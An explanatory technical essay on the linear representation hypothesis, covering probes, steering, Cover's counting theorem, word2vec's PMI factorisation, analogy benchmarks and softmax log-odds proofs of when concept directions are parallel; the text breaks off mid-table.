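# Why neural networks come to represent concepts as linear directions

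## What a linear representation is and what needs explaining

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode concepts as directions in the space of their internal activations. A concept, which many papers call a "feature", is a property of the input that a model may encode, such as grammatical number, sentiment or the language of a text. The idea first attracted much attention in 2013, when researchers found that the step from "king" to "queen" in a set of word vectors resembled the step from "man" to "woman". Researchers have since reported directions in large language models for sentiment, geographic location, truthfulness and many other concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 447 new papers that use the phrase in 2025, against 11 in 2023, and finds that many of them assume the hypothesis to justify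 a method.

These directions need explaining because nobody builds them into a language model. Training adjusts the model to predict the next word better, and many internal arrangements could in principle produce equally good predictions.

### From a text to a probability

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Each stage multiplies a list by a table of adjustable numbers (a matrix), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the result. These intermediate lists are the network's activations. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, or an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point, so activations have lengths and angles between them. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is zero when the vectors are perpendicular. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which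 runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

A language model takes a context x, the text so far, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in the text, the residual stream; every layer reads from it, computes something and adds its output back in. The vector that comes out at the end, just before the prediction, is the embedding f(x). The model also stores a vector g(y) for each token y, the unembedding. The inner product of f(x) and g(y) is the token's score, or logit, and a function named softmax turns scores into probabilities:

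p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum over all tokens y′.

An imaginary model with two dimensions and three tokens embeds the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" as f(x) = (2, 1).

| Token | Unembedding | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.73 |
| queen | (0, 2) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.27 |
| table | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.005 |

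The penalty in training is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. Here the penalty is 0.32 if that token was "king" and 1.32 if it was "queen". Gradient descent changes every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this many times.

The sum in the denominator cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, is 3 − 2 = 1 for "king" against "queen", which equals f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) = (2, 1)·(1, −1). So the dot product of f(x) with the difference between two unembeddings measures how strongly the context favours one token over the other.

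### Three findings under one name

Researchers use "linear" for at least three findings. The first is that a linear probe can decode the concept. A researcher labels activations h and fits weights w and a threshold b so that w·h + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. The second concerns counterfactual pairs, which are items that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". The vector from one item to the other is called the concept difference, and for a given concept these vectors are nearly parallel across contexts. The third is that adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, called steering, changes the output in the way the concept would suggest. In an experiment that Lee and colleagues recount, researchers at Anthropic raised the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model produced text about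 the bridge.

At the last step of a model, the effect of steering follows from arithmetic alone. Adding (0.5, −0.5) to the embedding above raises the log-odds of "king" over "queen" from 1 to 2, and it would raise them by exactly 1 in any other context, since the change is (0.5, −0.5)·(1, −1) = 1. In earlier layers, nonlinear computation comes between the added vector and the output, so consistent steering there is an empirical result.

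A probe's success also doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, meaning that the concept can be read off the activations, from its use, meaning that the model's later computation depends on it. Probes test only for formation, so they can succeed on information that the model's later layers ignore.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also gives a mathematical reason to distinguish steering vectors from probe weights. Suppose we change coordinates so that the second coordinate of every activation is multiplied by ten. The second coordinate of a steering vector must also be multiplied by ten, while the second weight of a probe must be divided by ten to keep its readings the same. If both were (1, 1) before, the steering vector is now (1, 10) and the probe is (1, 0.1). The angle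 between them is now about 79 degrees, yet each works exactly as well as before. They are different kinds of mathematical object, although both are stored as lists of numbers, so asking whether they "point the same way" only makes sense once we have chosen a geometry.

### Parallelism

Parallelism is the cosine similarity between concept differences for the same concept in different contexts. Add two tokens to the imaginary model, "man" at (3, 1) and "woman" at (1, 2). The concept differences are

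- g(king) − g(queen) = (1, 1) − (0, 2) = (1, −1)
- g(man) − g(woman) = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

Their inner product is 1·2 + (−1)·(−1) = 3 and their lengths are √2 and √5, so the parallelism is 3/√10, about 0.95. If "woman" were at (2, 0) instead, the second difference would be (1, 1) and the parallelism would be 0.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses the strict definition, in which a concept is linear if all its concept differences are positive multiples of one vector. The differences may vary in length but not in direction, so the parallelism is 1. The definition can apply to unembeddings, as here, or to embeddings, with pairs of contexts in place of pairs of tokens. Neuroscientists measure the same quantity in brain recordings and use the term "abstraction", usually citing *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus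 and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020).

The practical interest of parallelism is that it governs whether a probe carries over to a context it has never met. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider objects that vary in shape and colour. Fit a shape probe on red objects only, take its direction from the red concept difference, and try it on blue ones, with the threshold moved to the midpoint of the blue classes. If the blue scores are roughly bell-shaped, the error rate is about

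Φ(−(‖u‖ / 2σ) · α),

where α is the parallelism, ‖u‖ the length of the blue concept difference, σ the spread of the blue scores, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Say the ratio ‖u‖/2σ is 2. With α = 1 the probe errs on 2 per cent of blue objects, with α = 0.5 on 16 per cent, and with α = 0 on half of them, which is guessing.

Cosines between 0 and 1 can change without changing the model's predictions. The stretch described above raises the example's cosine from 0.95 to 0.995, and the predictions stay the same if the embeddings shrink to compensate. Exactly parallel vectors stay parallel under this stretch, so exact parallelism is a more robust property than any particular cosine below 1. Yao and colleagues make the general point that cosines depend on a geometry that the hypothesis does not specify.

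### Why decodability comes cheaply

How surprised should anyone be when a probe succeeds? Thomas Cover, then at the Stanford Research Institute, worked out the relevant count in the 1960s. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, so that any d of them are linearly independent. There are 2^N ways to sort them into two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, shows that a flat boundary through the origin can achieve exactly

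C(N, d) = 2 · Σ (N−1 choose i), summing over i from 0 to d−1,

of them.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a one-page proof that adds one point at a time. If some boundary that achieves a sorting of the old points can also pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old sorting gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(N, d−1) of the old sortings give rise to two. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this recurrence repeatedly gives the formula.

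Small cases show the pattern. In two dimensions a boundary achieves all 4 sortings of two points, 6 of the 8 sortings of three points, 8 of 16 for four points and 10 of 32 for five. The share is exactly one half at N = 2d, whatever d is, and as d grows the drop around that value becomes a cliff. With d = 4,096, a common width for a language model, the formula makes a random labelling of 7,800 points almost certain to be separable and a random labelling of 8,600 points almost certain not to be. (A probe with a free threshold behaves as if it had one more dimension.)

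So a researcher who fits a probe to 5,000 sentences in such a model will usually find a perfect separation even if the labels are random. But activations need not be in general position. When they lie in a few smaller subspaces, as in the cases that *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) treats, the number of labelings a probe can separate depends on how the activations are arranged.

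Researchers test probes on new sentences, where a probe trained on coin-toss labels would fail. Cover shows that separating randomly labelled points reveals little about new points until the training set is large, but he sets aside the case where points cluster by category. Real activations do cluster, and this helps the probe. If the activations formed tight clusters at random places, one for each combination of shape, colour, size and so on, Cover's count would apply to the clusters. With fewer than about 2d clusters, some boundary would probably put all the "square" ones on one side, and the probe would also classify new objects correctly if they fell into the same clusters. Its held-out accuracy would show that the activations distinguish the combinations, but not that "square" has a direction.

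A linear probe can decode a concept perfectly even when the concept corresponds to different directions in different contexts. Suppose the red circle is at (0, 0), the red square at (1, 0), the blue circle at (−1, 0) and the blue square at (−1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 2) gives the circles scores of 0 and −1 and both squares a score of 1, so a threshold at 0.5 decodes shape without error. But the difference between square and circle is (1, 0) for red objects and (0, 1) for blue ones, so the parallelism is zero. A probe fitted on red objects alone, with weights (1, 0), gives both blue objects the same score and so can't distinguish their shapes.

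Adding dimensions makes accidental separability more likely but accidental parallelism less likely. The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. A parallelism of 0.5 between two contexts is therefore far above what a random arrangement would give, though it falls well short of the strict definition. Some of this parallelism may come from the data, if the inputs already differ in the same way in every context, and a theory of training has to explain the rest.

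### The candidate explanations

The log-odds explanation starts from the identity in the numerical example, where the log-odds between two words equal the inner product of the context's embedding with the difference between the words' unembeddings. Suppose contexts shift the odds of "king" against "queen" by the same amounts as the odds of "man" against "woman". Then the two unembedding differences must have the same inner product with every embedding, so they can differ only in directions in which no embedding has a component.

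Another account emphasises the role of gradient descent. Many settings of a network's parameters can fit the data equally well, but gradient descent tends to reach one particular kind, a tendency called its implicit bias. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified training problem, settings of this kind make the differences in representation produced by changing the same concept parallel.

Linear readers are later parts of the network that start by multiplying the activations by a matrix. They can pick up a concept in a single step if it lies along a direction, so training should favour that layout. Lee and colleagues call the idea that such retrieval needs little computation largely speculative, and trace it to Henighan and Olah in 2023.

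In superposition, a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. On this account, a network has far more concepts to store than dimensions, but only a few of those concepts are present in any one text. Each activation can therefore be a sum of a few of these directions, and the slight overlap between them does little harm.

These accounts are compatible with one another, and all of them lead us to expect linear representations, so finding another linear concept does little to distinguish them. To be useful, an explanation has to predict which concepts become linear. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, for example, linear probes for black against white stones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" were 99 per cent accurate. Language models learn both the relation between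 a country and its capital and the relation between a company and its chief executive, but apparently encode only the first linearly.

An explanation should also account for the layers in which linear representations appear. The log-odds identity holds at the last step of the network, and the theorems built on it cover only that step. But in most of the experiments that Lee and colleagues collect, probing and steering work best in the middle layers; one study of a 28-layer model put the peak at layer 15 for properties such as refusal and sycophancy. An explanation should also account for how representations change during training. Theories about the end of training tend to predict a parallelism of 1, but when Yang and colleagues trained an image network on coloured shapes, its parallelism rose and fell before levelling off well below 1.

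An explanation must also be falsifiable. We already know that not all concepts are represented linearly, since some language models lay out the days of the week in a circle. But the weaker claim that some concepts are linear is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers who claim linearity to specify the model, layer, concept and test data. A theory of why linearity arises should be just as specific, and should predict at least one particular concept that will not be represented linearly.

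## Linear structure derived from word co-occurrence

The oldest proofs of linear structure concern word vectors, which give each word one vector whatever sentence it appears in. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that learns such vectors from raw text, and showed that simple arithmetic on them could solve analogies. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", one computes king − man + woman and picks the word with the nearest vector, leaving out the three words in the question. Their test set has 19,544 analogies, covering relations such as capitals, plurals, verb tenses and family relations. Word2vec is trained only on which words occur near each other, not on analogies, so an explanation of why the arithmetic works has to start with word co-occurrence.

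### What word2vec computes

Word2vec is usually trained by skip-gram with negative sampling. Every word w has two vectors, v(w) for when it is the word under consideration and u(w) for when it is a neighbour of another word. For every word w and neighbour c in the text, training raises the inner product v(w)·u(c). It also draws k words at random and lowers the inner product of v(w) with each of their u vectors. It does this by maximising log σ(v(w)·u(c)) for each real neighbour c and log σ(−v(w)·u(c)) for each random word c, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

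Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out in 2014 which inner products are optimal. Write z for the inner product of one particular pair. The real occurrences of the pair contribute p(w,c)·log σ(z) to the objective. Random draws hit the same pair in proportion to the separate frequencies of its words, so they contribute k·p(w)p(c)·log σ(−z). At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives

p(w,c)·σ(−z) = k·p(w)p(c)·σ(z).

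Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, it follows that

z = log [p(w,c) / (p(w)p(c))] − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words, which is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. If "throne" occurs near "king" eight times as often as expected by chance, the PMI is log 8, about 2.08. With k = 5, the optimal inner product is log 8 − log 5, or about 0.47. Word2vec therefore factorises the matrix of PMI values minus log k without constructing it, by learning two sets of vectors whose inner products approximate the matrix's entries.

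### When two differences coincide

Another way to write the PMI is log p(c|w) − log p(c). For two words with the same neighbour c, both log p(c) and log k cancel, so

(v(king) − v(queen))·u(c) = log [p(c|king) / p(c|queen)].

Suppose p(c|king)/p(c|queen) equals p(c|man)/p(c|woman) for every context word c. Then king − queen and man − woman have the same inner product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, the two differences must be the same vector.

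An imaginary language shows the calculation. The percentages are the shares of each context word among a word's neighbours.

| Context word | Near king | Near queen | Ratio | Near man | Near woman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 8% | 2% | 4 | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| her | 2% | 8% | 1/4 | 3% | 12% | 1/4 |
| throne | 4% | 4% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

If the context vectors of these three words are perpendicular and have length 1, the logarithms of the ratios are the coordinates of the differences, and both differences are (1.39, −1.39, 0). "Throne" is forty times as common near "king" as near "man", but this doesn't affect the differences because they depend only on the ratio within each pair.

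If the share of "throne" near "queen" falls by half to 2 per cent, the ratio for that word rises to 2 and king − queen becomes (1.39, −1.39, 0.69), while man − woman stays the same. The parallelism drops from 1 to 0.94. The sum king − man + woman now misses "queen" by 0.69, though "queen" may still be the nearest word. The parallelism falls to 0.71 only with eight such mismatched context words, each with its own axis.

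### Why the ratios should match

Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues proposed the ratio condition in 2014, when they introduced GloVe, another method for learning word vectors. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved that, for word2vec, the condition is necessary and sufficient provided the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly. That still leaves the question of why ordinary text would satisfy the condition.

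In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues modelled text as a random walk in which a vector for the current topic drifts slowly and each word appears with a probability proportional to exp(v(word)·topic). If the word vectors point evenly in all directions, averaging over topics makes the inner product of two word vectors proportional to their PMI, even when the vectors have few dimensions. This let them show that moderate violations of the ratio condition do little harm. But Ethayarajh and colleagues cite 2017 measurements by David Mimno and Laure Thompson, who found that word2vec's vectors generally aren't evenly spread. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, add that an even spread would make all directions in the PMI table equally important, whereas their importance in real text varies widely.

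Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales built on the idea of paraphrase. The words "king" and "woman" paraphrase "queen" and "man" if both pairs predict the same neighbours, so that p(c | king, woman) = p(c | queen, man) for every c. Suppose also that the two words in each pair occur independently of each other, both in general and near any given c. The PMI of a pair with c is then the sum of its two words' PMIs with c, so v(king) + v(woman) = v(queen) + v(man). Alex Gittens and colleagues made an earlier version of the argument in 2017, but they had to assume that all words are equally frequent, which is far from true of any language. Allen and Hospedales dropped that assumption in 2019 and gave error terms for the ways the other conditions can fail. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales offer no systematic evidence that the correspondence holds in practice.

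Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid assumptions about how text is generated. They treat the analogy as a parallelogram, whose opposite sides must be equally long and whose corners must lie in one plane, and turn these requirements into a condition on counts. The squared distance between two word vectors is a sum of inner products, so the PMI formula applies to it, and the distance depends only on PMI(x,y) + log p(x,y), which they call csPMI. An exact analogy therefore requires csPMI to be the same for king and queen as for man and woman, and the same for king and man as for queen and woman.

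The theorem instead assumes that the vectors fit the PMI table perfectly, that every word is equally likely to recur near itself, and that the context vectors are a scaled copy of the word vectors. (A later revision of the paper makes explicit some assumptions that its proofs require.) On Wikipedia, the correlation between csPMI and squared distance had a magnitude of about 0.5, rather than the 1 expected from the theorem. The results of a second test fit the theorem better. Across 14 types of analogy, the vectors solved fewer analogies of a given type when csPMI varied more among its word pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. Still, the theorem only replaces one condition on word counts with another, and doesn't explain why a corpus should meet either.

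### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the ratio condition from a model in which a word is a list of m yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and each attribute independently affects which other words appear near the word. In the simplest version, the co-occurrence ratio p(i,j)/(p(i)p(j)), whose logarithm is the PMI, is a product with one factor per attribute. The factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so in the ratio p(c|king)/p(c|queen) all factors except those for gender cancel. The same gender factors remain for "man" and "woman", so the ratio condition holds exactly.

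The model also shows what happens when the vectors have too few dimensions to fit the whole table. The standard way to compress a symmetric table uses its eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of scores, one per word, that multiplication by the table merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A word's coordinates are its scores on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each score multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. Korchinski and colleagues work this out for a vocabulary of four words. With a strength of 0.64 for royalty and 0.25 for gender, the table of co-occurrence ratios gives these coordinates:

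| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| king | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The eigenvalues, from left to right, are 4, 2.56, 1 and 0.64. With two dimensions, "king" and "queen" have the same vector. With three, king − queen and man − woman are both (0, 0, −1), so the analogy is perfect. Adding the fourth fits the table exactly, but the differences become (0, 0, −1, −0.8) and (0, 0, −1, 0.8), and their cosine similarity falls to 0.22.

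Taking logarithms removes the problem. It turns the product of factors into a sum and eliminates the last column, so the PMI table needs only m + 1 dimensions. Within the model, analogies from the PMI table are then exact however strong or weak the attributes are. Analogies from the raw table are fragile because the product of two strong attributes can outrank a single weak one. For example, strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 give a product of 0.72, so the compressed vectors include this unhelpful product before an attribute with strength 0.3. On Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors from the logarithmic table did better on Mikolov's analogies than vectors from the raw one, and that their accuracy levelled off as dimensions increased.

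Real counts are noisy, and most combinations of attributes have no word, but neither matters much in the model. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, and an attribute with strength 0.5 has an eigenvalue of about 141 in the PMI table. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every entry produces eigenvalues of only about 16, because random errors largely cancel. The analogies break down only when the vectors have so many dimensions that they include many noise eigenvectors. In another simulation, with twelve attributes, the analogies still held after 85 per cent of the words were removed at random. Korchinski and colleagues also allow a third, neutral value for words such as "table" that have no gender, and the male–female direction remains.

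The gender direction comes mostly from how often "king" and "queen" occur with other words, such as "his" and "her" in the example above, rather than with each other. In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed from the corpus the sentences that contained both members of a pair, for all the pairs in a relation, and the analogies persisted. In the attribute model, this removes just one entry from each word's row in the table and barely changes the eigenvectors. Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for each relation's own pairs to zero in their Wikipedia table and report minimal loss of accuracy. These results are a problem for csPMI as an account of the mechanism, because it ties the distance between "king" and "queen" to how often those two words occur together.

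The attribute model's conclusion is arguably built in, because the independence of attributes already implies the ratio condition. But the model also has consequences for logarithms, dimensions and missing pairs that could have turned out false, and these held up on Wikipedia. The paper acknowledges that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies.

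### What training finds when dimensions are scarce

Levy and Goldberg's formula describes a word2vec model with enough dimensions to fit the table. Real models have far fewer, and the formula doesn't determine which approximation they learn. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) show in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that the approximation with the smallest squared error is a poor guess. They trained vectors with 200 dimensions for 10,000 words on two billion words of Wikipedia. Word2vec solved 68.0 per cent of the analogies, while the least-squares approximation to the PMI table solved 8.4 per cent. The PMI of two words that rarely occur together is very negative, so those pairs dominate the least-squares fit.

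Their remedy is to approximate the training objective instead of its solution. Near the start of training all vectors are short, so they replace the objective with the first terms of its Taylor expansion around zero. They also weight the word pairs so that errors on all of them count equally, which word2vec's habit of skipping very frequent words roughly achieves anyway. Training then minimises the ordinary squared error to the table

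M*(i,j) = [p(i,j) − p(i)p(j)] / ½[p(i,j) + p(i)p(j)].

For words that occur together 1.2 times as often as expected by chance, M* and the PMI are both 0.18. When words occur together eight times as often as expected, M* is 1.56 and the PMI is 2.08. For words that never occur together, M* is −2 while the PMI is minus infinity, so these pairs can no longer dominate the fit. The best vectors can be computed directly from the top eigenvectors of M*, without any training.

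| Word vectors | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Trained on the simplified objective | 65.1% |
| Computed from the eigenvectors of M* | 66.3% |
| Least-squares fit to PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Least-squares fit to PMI | 8.4% |

Karkada and colleagues also solve for the vectors throughout training. From a very small random start, the vectors grow along one eigenvector of M* after another. Growth along each eigenvector follows an S-shaped curve and takes time of about (1/λ)·log(λ/s²), where λ is the eigenvalue and s the initial size, so an eigenvector with half the eigenvalue takes roughly twice as long. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. Gradient descent's tendency to learn the strongest regularities first is a form of implicit bias. The derivation for a random start is not yet a full proof, but the predicted curves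 closely match the Wikipedia runs and differ only mildly from word2vec's own curves.

Training first finds directions that correspond to topics. The words closest to the top three are personal names, words about government and words about places. No single eigenvector represents a concept such as gender or tense. The differences between the past tense and the "-ing" form of verbs (such as "went" and "going") lie mainly along a handful of eigenvectors, many of which concern history or change over time. Within one such relation, the differences look like a common vector plus random noise. As training adds eigenvectors, the common vector at first grows relative to the noise. Later eigenvectors add more noise than signal, so the differences become less parallel again. A larger word2vec model can therefore have less linear structure than a smaller one.

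### What analogy scores measure

Analogy scores can hide this decline. Karkada and colleagues give the example of Japan + (Paris − France), which should give "Tokyo". As dimensions increase, the sum gets further from "Tokyo", but it also gets further from the other words, so "Tokyo" remains the nearest. Excluding the three question words as possible answers also raises scores. If king − man + woman is closest to "king", the test can still count the answer as correct if "queen" is the next closest.

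Unsurprisingly, the scores depend heavily on the test. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe's vectors solved 75 per cent of the early analogies but under 30 per cent of those in BATS, a larger test set that Anna Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. Anna Rogers and colleagues made a related criticism in 2017, that vectors tend to do well when all four words are already closely related, so the tests may not measure analogical reasoning at all. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) takes up this criticism.

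These results refute the idea that word vectors represent every relation as a direction. They are weaker evidence against the theories, which predict uneven success. Even on Mikolov's test set, Ethayarajh and colleagues found an accuracy of 95.4 per cent for the capitals of well-known countries, 87.7 for plurals, 50.0 for turning adjectives into adverbs and 9.2 for currencies. They attribute the low scores to words with several meanings and a lack of data. In Wikipedia, a country and its currency occur together a median of 19 times, compared with 3,436 times for the well-known countries and their capitals. Analogies still work after their own pairs are deleted, so the number of joint occurrences may matter mainly as a sign of how well the corpus covers the individual words. Frequency in the training text also seems to matter in large language models. A fairer test of the theories would directly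 measure how parallel the vector differences are for each relation and compare the result with what the co-occurrence counts predict.

### From word vectors to language models

The cancellation argument also applies to language models, almost unchanged. The whole preceding text x replaces the context word, its embedding f(x) replaces u(c), and the unembedding g(y) replaces v(w). Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind and present it as extending the work on word vectors, though they consider the matching condition restrictive.

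The eigenvector theories are harder to apply to transformers. They assume that training can adjust the vector for each word and context word independently, and they need reliable counts for each combination. But most passages longer than a few words occur only once in any corpus, so their counts are unreliable. A transformer also computes the embeddings of all passages with the same weights, so training can't adjust one embedding without affecting others. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends Levy and Goldberg's approach to next-token prediction and finds concepts among the principal components of the training data's statistics, which are the directions in which those statistics vary most. However, exact solutions for how training proceeds rely on a squared error, whereas language models normally train with cross-entropy.

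Transformers only partly solve the problem of words with several meanings. A transformer's embedding depends on the sentence, so it can distinguish a river bank from a savings bank, but the token "bank" still has a single unembedding. None of these proofs applies to a transformer's middle layers, because each relies on an inner product that directly determines a probability.

The eigenvector argument, however, predicts that the months of the year lie on a circle rather than along a single direction. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, the eigenvectors are waves that run around the year, and the leading pair of waves gives the twelve months their positions on the circle.

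## Linear structure derived from next-token log-odds

The word-vector proofs assume that word2vec reproduces a table of co-occurrence statistics, which it does only approximately. Proofs about language models don't need this assumption, because softmax computes a model's output probabilities exactly from its inner products, whether or not those probabilities are accurate. This exact relationship makes it possible to prove when two concept differences are parallel.

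### The softmax identity

As in the numerical example of "king" and "queen", the softmax denominator, written Z(x), cancels from the log-odds of any two tokens y₀ and y₁:

log [p(y₀|x) / p(y₁|x)] = log [exp(f(x)·g(y₀)) / Z(x)] − log [exp(f(x)·g(y₁)) / Z(x)] = f(x)·(g(y₀) − g(y₁)).

The log-odds are therefore a linear function of the embedding, and a probe with weights g(y₀) − g(y₁) computes them exactly. This is true even of an untrained model with random weights. The identity holds however the model computes f(x), so it applies to both transformers and older recurrent networks. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues regard linear structure as a by-product of learning conditional probabilities, independent of the architecture.

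Next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between unembeddings. Adding the same vector to every unembedding changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the theorems concern differences such as g(king) − g(queen) rather than g(king) alone.

The identity gives each pair of tokens, such as "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", or "actor" and "actress", its own direction. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than a billion such pairs. The identity alone doesn't produce a direction for the concept of gender, because one exists only if the directions of the gendered pairs coincide.

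### When two token differences are parallel

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, prove the exact condition for two such directions to coincide, as their Lemma 8. Let a = g(king) − g(queen) and b = g(man) − g(woman). Then a and b are parallel, in the subspace that affects predictions, if and only if there is a number β ≠ 0 such that

log [p(king|x) / p(queen|x)] = β · log [p(man|x) / p(woman|x)] for every context x.

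The subspace, called N, is the space spanned by all differences between unembeddings, with every direction perpendicular to all embeddings removed. A component in a removed direction adds nothing to any log-odds, so it can't be inferred from the model's predictions. If the embeddings span the whole space, nothing is removed, and "parallel in N" has its ordinary meaning.

The proof is short. By the identity, the condition on the log-odds is f(x)·a = β f(x)·b, or

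f(x)·(a − βb) = 0 for every context x.

So a − βb is perpendicular to all embeddings and has no component in N, which means a and βb have the same component in N. The steps also work in reverse, which proves the converse.

The ratio condition for word vectors is the case β = 1. The lemma also allows other values, so the log-odds of "king" over "queen" could always change twice as much between contexts as the log-odds of "man" over "woman". If β is negative, the two vector differences point in opposite directions. The strict definition of a linear concept requires β to be positive, so that any context that favours "king" over "queen" also favours "man" over "woman".

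Consider three contexts with invented log-odds:

| Context | king : queen | man : woman | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He grew up to be a" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| "She grew up to be a" | −1.0 | −0.5 | 2 |
| "The statue in the square shows a" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

Suppose the embeddings of the contexts are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The log-odds are then the coordinates of the differences, so a = (2.0, −1.0, 0.6) and b = (1.0, −0.5, 0.9). With only the first two contexts, the third coordinate would not affect any prediction, and a would equal 2b in the other two coordinates. With the third context, the one about the statue, a − 2b = (0, 0, −1.2), and the parallelism is 0.91.

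The lemma doesn't determine how far the parallelism falls when proportionality isn't exact. If the third embedding were (0, 0, 10) and the log-odds stayed the same, the last coordinates would be 0.06 and 0.09, and the parallelism would be 0.999.

A model with only two dimensions could not reproduce this table. If it fitted the first two rows with embeddings that pointed in different directions, a would have to equal 2b, and every further context would have a quotient of 2. More generally, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, if two log-odds are proportional in 4,096 contexts with linearly independent embeddings, they are proportional in every context. Having too few dimensions may therefore make a model's log-odds more proportional than those of the text it learned from.

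### What breaks the proportion in English

Some contexts favour "queen" over "king" without favouring "woman" over "man" to a similar degree. In chess, for example, "queen" is much likelier than "king" after "She resigned soon after losing her", because a player can't lose the king and play on. "The hive needs a new" also favours "queen" for reasons unrelated to women, and "It was every" favours "man" because of the phrase "every man for himself". A model that has learned these uses can't have exactly proportional log-odds for the two pairs, so king − queen and man − woman can't be exactly parallel.

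The vectors a and b may still be nearly parallel. If the embeddings of texts about chess and bees share a few directions that other texts hardly use, the mismatch a − βb can lie entirely in those directions. Ordinary texts about people would still yield a common gender direction.

The lemma's condition must also hold in contexts where neither word is plausible. After "Two plus two equals", a model gives both "king" and "queen" tiny probabilities. The training loss depends on the probability of the token that followed, so it barely constrains the ratio between these two. Training on text alone therefore can't guarantee that the condition holds, even if English were perfectly regular.

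A similar argument applies to embeddings. When we change "he" to "she" in a context, the log-odds between any two tokens change by the inner product of the difference between the context embeddings and the difference between the tokens' unembeddings. Two such changes are parallel, apart from directions that don't affect predictions, exactly when the log-odds shifts from one are a constant multiple of the shifts from the other across all pairs of tokens. This is a strong requirement. In "He was crowned", the change matters mostly for "king" and "queen", and in "He waited tables as a" it matters mostly for "waiter" and "waitress". For the embedding differences to be parallel, the change in the first sentence must also shift the log-odds between "waiter" and "waitress" by the right amount, and the change in the second must do the same for "king" and "queen".

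### A model of text with concepts in it

Lemma 8 doesn't involve concepts. As Marconato and colleagues point out, the difference between two strings of random characters could be parallel to the difference between two other such strings. To derive a direction for gender, one has to specify how gender influences text.

Jiang and colleagues use m binary concepts, such as royal or non-royal and male or female. An injective map gives each of the 2^m combinations of values its own token, so the token reveals the value of every concept. Each token therefore has a counterpart that differs from it only in gender.

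A context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The probability of the next token is the probability of its combination of concept values, given the concepts that the context has fixed. Three concepts give 8 tokens, since each concept is either on or off in a token, and 27 kinds of context, since a context can also leave a concept open. The concepts may depend on one another, and a graph records the direct dependencies. The model replaces the transformer with two lookup tables, where f assigns a freely adjustable vector to each kind of context and g assigns one to each token.

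Suppose that 10 per cent of tokens are royal and 60 per cent are male, and that the two properties are independent. The last two columns give the log-odds.

| The context fixes | king | queen | man | woman | king : queen | man : woman |
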